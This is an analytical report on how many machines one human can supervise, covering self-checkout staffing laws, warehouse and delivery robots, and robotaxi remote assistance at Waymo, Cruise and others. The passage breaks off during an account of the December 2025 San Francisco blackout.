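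When a drugstore or large food store in Long Beach has more than one self-checkout station open, city law requires at least one employee for every three stations, and a staffed checkout as well. The law took effect on 21 September 2025 (California Employment Law Report, *Long Beach Cracks Down on Self Checkout*, 2025). Managers don't count towards the ratio (Rosenquist and Sarchet, *Checkout Checkmate*). The attendant may have no other duty that would interfere with "direct visual inspection" of the stations (Mondaq, *New Long Beach Ordinance Requires Human Cashiers at All Times*). The law therefore requires continuous monitoring, so a store can't comply by having a shelf-stacker come over when a light flashes.

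The law also reduces the exception rate by limiting customers to 15 items at self-checkout and barring items that require identification or carry a security tag. Age checks and security tags were the two most frequent interruptions in the ECR survey, although California already barred alcohol from self-checkout. An attendant in Long Beach should therefore have fewer stations and fewer interruptions from each, and any later fall in theft might come from either change.

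Two other California cities copied most of this. The City of Costa Mesa's *Summary of Adopted Ordinance No. 2026-02* (2026) records that the council adopted its law on 17 February 2026 by five votes to two, and the city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* page gives 20 April as the effective date. California Workplace Law Blog's *City of Costa Mesa to Require Staffing for Self Check Out* (2026) confirms that the law includes the 1:3 ratio. Santa Ana's version took effect on 18 June 2026. It also lets stores consider "operational and logistical feasibility" in how they meet the ratio, according to the City of Santa Ana's *Second Reading of an Ordinance Establishing Staffing and Operational Standards* (2026). A store could presumably cite that clause if an attendant was on a break.

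In all three cities, customers and employees can sue. The penalty starts at $100 per employee and rises by $100 a day to a maximum of $1,000 per employee per day. Santa Ana's text counts every employee of the store, not just the missing attendants, so a supermarket with 80 staff could owe $8,000 for the first day and $80,000 for the tenth. Costa Mesa gives stores 15 days to fix a problem after a written complaint before anyone can sue.

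Rhode Island passed the first statewide self-checkout law in June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) requires one manual checkout for every three self-checkout stations in operation. Anyone monitoring the self-checkout must have no other duties, but the law doesn't limit how many stations that person may watch. With nine stations open, a Rhode Island store needs three cashiers but could have one attendant watching all nine stations, while a Long Beach store needs three attendants and at least one cashier. UFCW (2026) described the law as requiring one worker for every three self-checkout stands, which could be mistaken for a limit on stations per attendant.

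Rhode Island's ratio doesn't apply before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m. or during emergencies and severe weather alerts. A first violation brings only a warning, and later violations carry fines of up to $500 a day. *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) lists similar proposals that were pending in July 2026 in Massachusetts, Ohio, New York City and Anaheim, along with another California bill.

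### What has happened since

The clearest effect so far is that some stores closed their self-checkout lanes. LAist counted at least four Albertsons-owned supermarkets in the Long Beach area that did so within about a month, and the city's law covers a little more than a dozen stores. The company preferred closing the lanes at those stores to complying, at least at first. This doesn't show that 1:3 is unworkable, since other stores kept their machines on and a company fighting similar laws elsewhere has a reason to draw attention to the law's drawbacks.

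Long Beach doesn't appear to have published any measurement of the law's effect on theft or waiting times. Costa Mesa plans to review its own law in 2027. A before-and-after comparison would prove little, because recorded shoplifting in Long Beach fell 8% before the law existed, from 819 cases in the early months of 2024 to 753 in the same months of 2025. California had also just toughened its penalties for theft. Modica found no local data that separated theft at self-checkout from other shoplifting, so the city had no baseline for self-checkout theft. Closing self-checkouts would also reduce theft there, even if total shoplifting stayed the same.

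### The argument over a fixed number

A fixed ratio is easy to enforce because any customer can count nine stations and two attendants. A limit based on the exception rate would be harder to enforce because customers can't measure that rate. This matters because the cities rely on private lawsuits to enforce the law. Modica estimated that having the city enforce it could take three to five more staff and cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

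The unions also argue that the ratio protects workers. A bakery manager at an Albertsons in Santa Ana, speaking through UFCW Local 324, said that customers often had to leave the self-checkout to look for help. In the ECR survey, a third of attendants reported violence or verbal abuse at least weekly, and those watching more stations reported it more often. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) analysed survey answers from more than 14,000 workers at large US service companies. In stores with self-checkout, 29% of workers said the store was always short of staff, compared with 23% in stores without it. The gap remained after adjusting for wages, job tenure and other differences between workers. Self-checkout may not be the cause, though, because chains that staff their stores thinly may be more likely to install it. The survey supports the complaint about understaffing,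 but it can't show what the ratio should be because the question concerned the whole store.

Retailers' public objections have mostly concerned prices and theft. An Albertsons representative told Santa Ana's council that thieves typically walk out the front door without going near a checkout. The California Grocers Association pointed out that most employers discourage staff from intervening in a theft, so extra attendants might see more theft without stopping it. This is a fair point about determined thieves, but it is weaker for missed scans, where a polite reminder may be enough, and for people who steal only when nobody is looking.

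A better reason to doubt a single number comes from ECR Retail Loss, which calls the ratio a reasonable starting point but says staffing should also reflect how many customers use the stations, how sharply demand peaks, how many alerts the system generates and how much crime the store faces. In the earlier example, if better machines stopped every 20 minutes instead of every 10, helping customers at six stations would take about 15% of the attendant's time, nearly the same as at three stations with the worse machines. Technology can also take over some of the watching. One retailer in Hopkins's study cut walkaways by 28% with exit gates, and software that detects missed scans reduced losses by 9%. Under a 1:3 law, a store that buys such equipment must still hire as many attendants as one that doesn't.

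Some supporters are concerned with jobs instead. Megan Cotter, who sponsored the Rhode Island bill, called self-checkout "a jobs issue" in comments reported by Legal Newsline. A ratio of cashiers to machines makes sense for that purpose, however many stations one person can watch.

No one seems to have offered evidence for a limit of three stations per attendant. Modica's memo suggested three or four as a less strict alternative to two, without data for any of these numbers. The City of Santa Ana's *Self-Service Checkout Operations* (2026) says that appropriate staffing can reduce theft and improve safety, but doesn't explain why it chose three. Rhode Island's bill also began with a limit of two, according to BillTrack50, and ended with three. Three looks like a political compromise that later laws copied.

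Supporters of the Long Beach measure did cite research, but only for the claim that self-checkout causes theft, and they misstated some of it. The council item said that self-checkout accounts for 20% to 25% of retailers' total losses, but Beck's respondents were estimating its share of *unexplained* losses. Advocates also said that self-checkout causes nearly half of all malicious losses in retail. This looks like a reversal of another of Beck's findings, that retailers estimated 48% of self-checkout losses were malicious.

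The best available evidence on the ratio itself is the ECR survey, which asked attendants how many stations they could manage. About 53% said one to four, 31% said five or six, and 16% said seven or more. Those answers support a limit of four as well as they support a limit of three, and almost half of the attendants thought they could handle at least five. The answers are also opinions from people who would benefit from a lighter workload. A city could get a firmer answer by having a few stores run at 1:3, 1:4 and 1:6 in randomly chosen weeks, using cameras to count missed scans and machine logs to measure how long customers wait.

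## How many warehouse and delivery robots does one operator support?

A self-checkout attendant can walk over to a locked till, but the person helping a warehouse or delivery robot may be in another building, looking at a camera image. A remote operator can fix only problems that take a few clicks or some remote steering, and someone near the robot has to handle the rest. Remote operators and floor technicians therefore need separate supervision ratios.

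### When a picking robot gets stuck

A picking robot is a mechanical arm that takes goods from a bin or shelf to fill orders. Its grasp can fail, perhaps because a suction cup won't seal against a crumpled bag. It may not recognise an item, such as shampoo in new packaging. Items can also jam, like a box wedged in the corner of a bin.

A remote worker can often solve the first two problems from a picture, by choosing a flatter spot on the bag or marking where one bottle ends and the next begins. The robot then tries again. Papallas and Dogar (2019), in *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop*, tested a similar division of labour on a harder problem, reaching an object at the back of a crowded shelf. The operator clicked on an object that was in the way and then on where it should go, and the software worked out how to push it there.

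In simulation, this help raised the success rate from 28% with the best automatic method to 72%, and took the operator about 14 seconds per shelf. With the operator's guidance, a real robot succeeded on seven shelves out of ten, compared with one and two for two automatic planners. The operator knew the system well, and motion-capture cameras supplied the positions of the objects. A new worker with an ordinary camera image would probably be slower.

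The tests on the real robot also showed why a robot may not detect that it needs help. One of the automatic planners found no plan for four of the ten shelves. It found plans for the other six, but five of them failed in execution because the objects didn't move as the software had predicted. In such failures, the robot missed its target, hit the shelf or dropped something on the floor. If the robot had requested help only when it had no plan, it would have requested help in four of its nine failures.

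Most robot arms can't reach an object on the floor, so a technician has to pick it up. Jams often need a technician too, and a small physical change can cause a jam. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm place a disk over a rod that they gradually thickened with tape. The arm ended up succeeding in 60% of attempts with six layers of tape and 30% with seven. With eight, it never succeeded and triggered its safety stop. Going from six layers to eight added only 0.7 millimetres to the rod. A slightly thicker box could cause similar trouble in a warehouse.

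Suppose each robot in a warehouse has ten exceptions an hour. A remote worker resolves nine of them in 15 seconds each, and the tenth takes a technician five minutes. If nobody should be busy more than 70% of the time, a remote worker can support 18 robots but a technician only eight. A warehouse with 72 robots would need four remote workers and nine technicians. The company could truthfully advertise a ratio of 1:18, although it has one person on duty for every five or six robots.

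### Guiding four robots at once

Papallas and Dogar also tested the effect of dividing the operator's attention. The same person guided simulated robots through 40 runs one at a time, then another 40 in groups of four. The success rate was 70% with one robot and 60% with four, a difference of only four runs, which could easily be chance.

The operator spent an average of 13 seconds guiding the robot when there was only one and 21 seconds guiding each robot when there were four, although these times varied widely. The operator may have needed the extra time to work out what each robot had been doing. Robots in the groups of four also waited about 15 seconds for input.

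Engineers often estimate a ratio by timing one robot, which can overestimate how many robots a person can supervise. The fan-out formula gives nine or ten robots per person with the single-robot times, but about seven with the times from the groups of four. Handling time might rise further with seven robots on the screen, so engineers planning for a 1:10 ratio should measure it while one person supervises ten robots.

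### An estimate for ten robots

Qiao and colleagues based their estimate on a single robot arm. It practised four difficult tasks, such as putting a disk on a rod. After each attempt, it did the easier reverse task, such as taking the disk off, so it could try again. When the reverse task failed, the robot stopped and a person put everything back. That person's work resembles the floor technician's job more than the remote worker's.

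Researchers recorded how long a robot ran while practicing each task and how long a person spent helping it, then calculated how busy one person would be with ten such robots.

| Task | Robot running time | Person's time | Estimated utilisation with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 seconds | 21 seconds | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 seconds | 45 seconds | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 seconds | 42 seconds | 30.8% |
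| Brush | 1,030 seconds | 23 seconds | 22.3% |

Nobody ran ten robots, so the plentiful room these percentages seem to leave for more robots is untested. The calculation multiplies one robot's figures by ten, on the assumption that the person would be just as quick with all of them. Qiao and colleagues point out that the averages don't limit how many robots might need help at once or how long they might wait.

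The estimate is also very sensitive to handling time. In the disk task, the robot failed to reset the scene in 20% of cycles. The robot made 60 practice attempts, so if a reset followed each one, the person stepped in about 12 times, for less than two seconds each. That leaves no time to notice the problem or walk to the robot. Adding 15 seconds to each intervention would raise utilisation with ten robots from 8.5% to about 80%.

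The exception rate alone would have been a poor guide to the person's workload. Resets failed four times as often in the disk task as in the mouse task, but the disk task took less than half as much of the person's time.

More events would also count as exceptions in a warehouse. Even after training, the arm failed in 30% of its attempts at the difficult tasks, but those failures needed no help because they still provided useful training data. In a warehouse, somebody or something has to fetch the item after every failed pick. The estimate also leaves out the 16 to 20 minutes a person spent demonstrating each task beforehand. Ten robots doing the same task could share those demonstrations, but a warehouse with constantly changing stock might often need new ones.

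### Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery app Baemin, has published figures at several points for its working fleet of delivery robots, called Dilly. The robots carry groceries along pavements and over crossings to the ground floor of the customer's building. During a 2021 trial at an apartment complex in Suwon, control-centre staff still accompanied the robot, according to Asia Business Daily's *Oh?*.

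The commercial service began in February 2025 in Seoul's Gangnam district, without staff beside the robots. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that at launch, one remote operator had to watch two or three robots continuously on a screen. By April 2026 an operator was responsible for ten or more, and by December for more than 20. Interventions per delivery fell to about one-eighth of their initial level over the same period, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). The opening hours at launch come from Asia Business Daily's *"B Mart Orders Delivered by Robots"... Baemin Launches Unmanned Robot Delivery Service*. The rest of the table comes from Woowa, and no outside body appears to have checked it.

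| | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the fleet | 4 | More than 20 |
| Robots per remote operator | 2 or 3 | More than 20 |
| Opening hours | Weekdays, 2 p.m. to 9 p.m. | 14 hours a day |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | About 2.5 km |
| Distance driven autonomously per month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
| Interventions per delivery | Starting level | About one-eighth of that |

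At first sight, the increase in robots per operator is in proportion to the eightfold fall in interventions. If each robot needs help an eighth as often, one operator can help eight times as many, and going from two or three robots to 20 is a 6.7-fold to tenfold increase.

However, an operator's workload depends on interventions per *hour*, and each robot now makes many more deliveries per hour. At launch, four robots were available for seven hours on about 20 weekdays a month, or 560 robot-hours. They covered 56 km, or 100 metres per robot-hour. Now, 20 robots working 14 hours a day for 30 days provide 8,400 robot-hours and cover 7,000 km, or about 830 metres per robot-hour. Distance per robot-hour has risen about eightfold, but the average delivery is 17% longer, so deliveries per robot-hour have risen about sevenfold.

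A robot that makes seven times as many deliveries, with an eighth as many interventions per delivery, needs help almost as often per hour as it did at launch. An operator with 20 robots would handle about seven times as many interventions per hour as an operator with two or three did in 2025. This estimate is rough, partly because the 56 km may not cover a full month. If it covers only the first week, interventions per robot-hour have fallen by more than three-quarters, but the operator with 20 robots would still handle nearly twice as many per hour as before.

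Fewer exceptions therefore can't fully explain the new ratio. The change in how operators supervise the robots probably matters more. Woowa attributes the ratio to changes in its control system, which moved operators from continuous monitoring to helping on request. In 2025, operators may have had few interventions to handle, but watching the screens took up all their time.

Fleet size also limits the ratio. 변 puts the fleet at 20 robots, so one operator now covers roughly all of it. At launch, the highest ratio Woowa could have reported was 1:4. The published ratio would be the same whether an operator could manage 40 robots or was already struggling at busy times.

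### How busy is the operator?

Woowa's robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The remaining 0.8% comes to about 56 km a month, or 8 metres in every kilometre. According to the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), remote staff steer the robot "through every crosswalk". That is hard to reconcile with so short a distance, since many Seoul roads are more than 8 metres wide.

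The percentage doesn't show how often people intervene. If an operator steers a robot for 50 metres each time, 56 km a month means fewer than three interventions an hour across the fleet. At 10 metres each time, it means about 13. If each intervention takes two minutes, the operator would be busy 9% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. Interventions in which the robot stays still, such as when the operator looks at an image and tells it to wait, would add to both figures.

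Either workload would be manageable on average, so a ratio of 1:20 is plausible for a service of this kind, but it may not hold as the service changes. A lighter model introduced in summer 2026 may travel at up to 15 km/h, compared with 10 km/h for the old one (전, 2026, *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*). Faster robots can make more deliveries per hour, so they reach the next difficult spot sooner. Woowa also plans to deliver to apartment doors in 2027 (Lim, 2026, *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*). Lifts and locked entrances would cause new exceptions, and a remote operator may not be able to free a robot from a lift.

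Woowa's robotics chief, Kim Byung-oh, expects the business to become profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*). That fleet would need 100 to 150 remote operators on duty if each supervised 20 robots, or about 670 to 1,000 if each supervised three. These figures exclude the people who load groceries or collect broken-down robots.

### Serve Robotics and problems that remote staff miss

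Serve Robotics, a US company with more than 2,000 delivery robots according to Rojas, announced in December 2026 that new driving software had cut supervisor interventions by a third and made its robots more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places. If interventions fell by a third per hour, an operator could support 1.5 times as many robots with the same amount of work. If they fell by a third per mile, including in crowded places, the operator would get as many requests per hour from robots there as before, because each robot would travel 1.5 times as far in an hour.

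Passers-by do some of the work that a company's field staff would otherwise do, and no company would count them in its supervision ratio. Rojas cites research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot.

A robot can also cause trouble without getting stuck. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and that the system meant to predict people's movements and give way had instead put the robot in the man's path. If the robot reported nothing, this was a silent error. An operator watching two or three robots might have caught it, but one waiting for requests from 20 probably would not have.

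The change Woowa made may cause operators to miss such errors, but its published figures aren't enough to tell whether it does. Lee reports that 93% of surveyed customers were satisfied, but gives no figures for collisions, injuries or damaged goods. Pedestrians are the people most at risk from a pavement robot, and a customer survey doesn't cover them. To test whether having more robots per operator causes more accidents, a company would need to record collisions per kilometre and the number of operators on duty at the time, then compare shifts on similar routes.

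## How many driverless vehicles does one remote assistant cover?

Remote staff for driverless cars in the United States mostly answer requests from vehicles they aren't watching, as Woowa's operators now do. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had about 43 vehicles for each remote worker on duty in February 2026, though perhaps only half of those vehicles were moving at any moment. Its main US competitors don't publish a ratio.

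### Remote assistance and remote driving

In *remote assistance*, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle's software drives and may reject the advice. In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link.

The ratio depends largely on whether the person drives the vehicle remotely or only advises it. A remote driver can't look away while the vehicle is moving, so a firm can have fewer drivers than vehicles only because vehicles spend part of the day parked or at a loading dock. In simulations, remotely driven trucks needed about one driver for every two trucks. A car that needs 20 seconds of advice every ten minutes leaves its assistant free for the rest of that time, and the fan-out formula gives 31 such cars per person.

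Remote driving also needs a faster connection. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres in that time. The companies that answered Markey's questions reported average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Markey treats the longer delays as a serious risk, but they matter less for advice, because the assistant usually needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. Advice can still be out of date when it arrives, so the car has to check it against its sensor data.

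Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff don't drive vehicles remotely. Tesla, the exception, said that if nothing else works, an operator can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, which saves waiting for someone to collect it. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that nobody had ever used it outside training. An operator who is driving one car can't advise another, so even rare use of these tools takes some capacity away from the rest of the fleet.

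### One request at Waymo

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a van blocking its lane. According to Waymo's letter, the car may send a request even if it is confident that it can get past, because Waymo designed its cars to seek more context when a situation is ambiguous. Software assigns the request to a free agent certified for that type of question. The signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between the car and a US centre, or 250 milliseconds if the agent is in the Philippines, where about half of the agents work.

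The car stays in control while the agent looks at the scene. Most of the time it works out the answer before the agent responds. Otherwise the agent responds, on average within seconds of the request, and may suggest a path around the van. The car then determines whether the path is safe. In one example Waymo published, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

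The agent then returns to a general pool, and the next request may come from a car in another city. Agents don't monitor cars between requests, so they know nothing about a car's journey when its request arrives. This would normally make requests take longer to handle, but Waymo avoids much of that delay by having the car send a specific question. However, an agent who answers a narrow question in a few seconds may not notice other problems.

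Pooling agents makes a high ratio of vehicles to agents possible. Suppose any of 70 agents could take any request, requests arrived at random, and each agent was busy 70% of the time. Only about 0.3% of requests would have to wait. If certifications split the same staff into seven groups of ten, about 22% would. Waymo's real pool lies between these cases, since agents hold different certifications and some probably hold several. Both calculations also assume that cars need help independently of one another, but many robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco and Wuhan.

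### Working out Waymo's ratio

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the figures needed for a rough estimate of vehicles per remote assistant. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week, the fleet drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides.

Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives 43 vehicles owned per agent on duty. This includes vehicles that were charging or parked.

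Mileage is a better guide to the agents' work, because a parked car rarely needs advice. Seventy agents on duty for all 168 hours of the week provide 11,760 agent-hours. Dividing four million miles by that total gives about 340 miles per agent-hour, and the same calculation for rides gives 34 per agent-hour.

Waymo doesn't publish its cars' average speed, so estimating how many are driving at once requires assuming one. The fleet covers about 23,800 miles in an average hour. If the cars average 15 mph, including stops at traffic lights, about 1,600 are driving at once, or 23 per remote assistant. At 10 mph there would be 34 per assistant, and at 20 mph there would be 17.

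These figures are all averages over a week. More people want taxis at 6 p.m. than at 4 a.m., and Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff. Its agents also work staggered shifts. The ratio at the busiest time could be higher or lower than 1:23, depending on how closely staffing follows demand.

The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team. Waymo doesn't say how many belong to that team, but if 20 did, the other 50 would cover about 32 moving cars each. The team's work can take much longer than a few seconds. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

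One remote assistant can answer many short requests, so a small staff doesn't show that cars rarely ask for help. An agent who spends 20 seconds on each answer and is busy 70% of the time can give 126 answers an hour. At 340 miles per agent-hour, that would allow one answer every 2.7 miles, or one every eight miles if answers take a minute. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that such a small staff shows the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. Waymo's cars may need far less help than the rates above, but the staffing figures only set an upper limit on how often agents answer, and they don't count requests that cars resolve before anyone answers.

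### How the ratio may have changed since

Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer count of its remote assistants, although its fleet has grown by about half. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company had 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. A recall announced on 30 November covered the entire fleet of 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require Waymo to add about 3,500 vehicles in December.

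If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would now cover 64 vehicles, but Waymo has probably hired more. Keeping the February ratio for 20,000 vehicles would take about 470 agents on duty at any time. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves. If requests per mile halved and nothing else changed, about 235 agents could cover the same fleet.

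Rides would be a poor basis for these forecasts because the agents' work is likely to follow total miles more closely. An empty car can get stuck behind a van as easily as a full one. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, not far below its total for all six cities in February. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

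### Cruise, Tesla, Zoox and China

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors stopped funding in 2024, disclosed more than any company in Markey's investigation. In November 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise also told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that a car began a session every four to five miles, although many sessions were resolved before a person looked at them.

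The figures of 1.5 workers per vehicle and one worker per 15 to 20 vehicles can both be accurate, because the first includes people such as mechanics and cleaners. The second ratio was plausible given how often Cruise's cars needed help. If 15 cars each need help 2% of the time, their assistant is busy 30% of the time. If 20 cars each need help 4% of the time, the assistant is busy 80% of the time. That is above the 70% at which performance tends to drop, and it leaves little spare time for hours when the cars need more help than usual.

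Waymo's ratio of about 23 moving cars per agent is weak evidence that its technology is only slightly better than Cruise's was, because the two companies may have counted sessions, vehicles and staff differently. If Waymo's cars needed a session as often as Cruise's did, every four to five miles, each agent would receive 68 to 85 requests an hour, or about one every 42 to 53 seconds. That could be manageable if most requests were resolved without the agent's help.

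Tesla told Markey that its operators work in Austin and Palo Alto, but did not say how many it has. The operators answer requests from riders as well as cars, so a rider's question about the route can take up time needed to help a stuck car. Any ratio of cars to operators for Tesla would have to account for both kinds of request.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also gives no ratio, but it withdraws robotaxis when its assistants are too busy, which may be a more useful rule. Suppose each car needs 20 seconds of help after every ten minutes of driving, and a company wants its assistants to be busy no more than 70% of the time. Each assistant can then cover about 21 cars. If heavy rain and road closures double the frequency of requests, the limit drops to 11, and a company that followed this rule would have to take nearly half its cars off the road or find more staff. A fixed ratio of 1:21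 would let all the cars stay out, but assistants would be busy almost all the time and cars would have to wait for help. Zoox doesn't disclose how busy its assistants must be before it withdraws cars, so outsiders can't tell how cautious its rule is.

Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly for road safety and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, said in 2025 that it aimed for one assistant for every 30 vehicles by the end of that year. The old rule is weak evidence about technology, because a company with excellent software had to employ as many operators per vehicle as one with poor software. If Chinese cars needed help 3% of the time, as Cruise's roughly did, an operator with three cars would have been busy 9% of the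 time. Human Progress nonetheless compares the rule with Waymo's 70 agents to argue that Waymo is far ahead.

| Fleet | Vehicles per remote worker on duty | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 owned, or about 23 moving | Calculated from company figures, assuming an average of 15 mph |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Company statement |
| Tesla, 2026 | Not published | |
| Zoox, 2026 | Not published; varies with how busy staff are | Company letter |
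| China's earlier rule | No more than about 3 | Regulation, as reported by Human Progress |
| Remotely driven trucks | About 2 | Simulation |

### Why companies withhold intervention rates

The seven companies that refused to tell Markey how often their staff help gave different reasons in their letters. Waymo and Tesla cited trade secrets, and Waymo added that the data would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. Nuro wrote that publishing operational details could create security vulnerabilities. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, but offered a private briefing on its operations. May Mobility said that its rate changes quickly as the technology improves, and objected to the lack of a standard way of counting. Motional and Zoox gave no specific reason.

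Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. A company could meet that objection by counting only the requests that a person answers. Answered requests per thousand miles and the average handling time would be enough to estimate how busy the staff are, without revealing what the requests were about. The commercial argument is harder to dismiss. Competitors could use the same two numbers to estimate Waymo's staffing costs, and a company that published them alone would put itself at a disadvantage, which is a reason for regulators to require them from every company.

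Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. If all other kinds of request had stayed as frequent as before, total requests would have fallen by about 89%. But Motional gives no totals, and other kinds of request may have become more common as its cars took on harder routes. The average handling time may also have changed. If software handles the easy cases, the remaining ones could take people longer, so a company could halve its requests without being able to double the number of vehicles per assistant.

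Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. That is a reasonable point about marketing, but a low rate of help requests doesn't prove that the cars are safe, because they may be making errors that don't trigger a request.

### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions were required to stop.

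An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan, who answered no. The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had already passed the bus by then, and another followed the Waymo car past it, but nobody crashed.

The car would have done better if it had received no answer and stayed where it was, yet this request went well by most measures of remote assistance. The car flagged its uncertainty, stopped safely and sent the right question, and the assistant answered while the bus was still loading. In the machine-repair model, the request would count as a short exception that put a machine back to work.

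The car's ability to reject unsafe advice didn't prevent the mistake either. Markey's report treats the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. The case also suggests a limit to this safeguard. A car can check a suggested path for cyclists and parked vans because its sensors detect them. When the car asks for help because it can't tell what it is seeing, checking the answer is much harder, since it wouldn't have needed to ask if it could reliably identify a false "no".

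Markey asks in his report whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and the staff whom Waymo allows to hold only a foreign licence are in the Philippines. The typical connection delay of 150 milliseconds is also short compared with the time a bus takes to load children. The agent may have misread the image, answered too fast or taken a cue from passing drivers, but the NTSB has not said whether any of these happened.

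Even very accurate remote assistants would make a noticeable number of mistakes across a large fleet. If Waymo's assistants answered one request for every 20 miles, they would answer 200,000 a week at February's mileage. With 99.9% accuracy, they would get 200 a week wrong. Most mistakes would probably cause at most a delay, but a few might involve children near a bus.

Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, checks samples of their work and suspends their certification after a mistake. It could also require two agents to agree on the most dangerous questions, such as whether a car should pass a possible school bus. If one request in a hundred were of this kind, the second opinion would add about 1% to the agents' total work and barely change the number of cars each agent could cover.

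The NTSB's account is preliminary, and as of September 2026 it gave no probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports the board has added a 25 March incident to the investigation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo's problem with school buses extends beyond one agent's answer. In December 2025, after installing a software update, it issued a recall over software that could cause its cars to pass stopped buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, said in November 2026 that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. The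 regulator is now examining whether the update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that its cars have received no citations since March. Neither agency appears to have said how many of the incidents involved a remote agent.

That number would help to show whether agents gave wrong answers or the cars drove past without asking. If agents gave wrong answers, better images, training or second opinions might help. If the cars didn't ask, adding agents would make no difference, because Waymo's agents don't watch cars that haven't requested help. Rivers says the recall of 30 November followed cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The same limit may apply to that recall, because a car that doesn't recognise that a lane is closed wouldn't request help.

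## What happens when many machines need help at once?

One Waymo assistant can cover about 23 moving cars because the cars usually need help at different times. In a *demand surge*, many machines need help at once for the same reason, such as a power cut. A staffing ratio that works on an ordinary day can then leave most of them waiting. Robotaxis stopped in large numbers in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, three months later. Remote staff in San Francisco couldn't answer requests fast enough, while the cars in Wuhan probably lost contact with staff.

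### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. A car that has asked waits until somebody answers.

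Some signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed those junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

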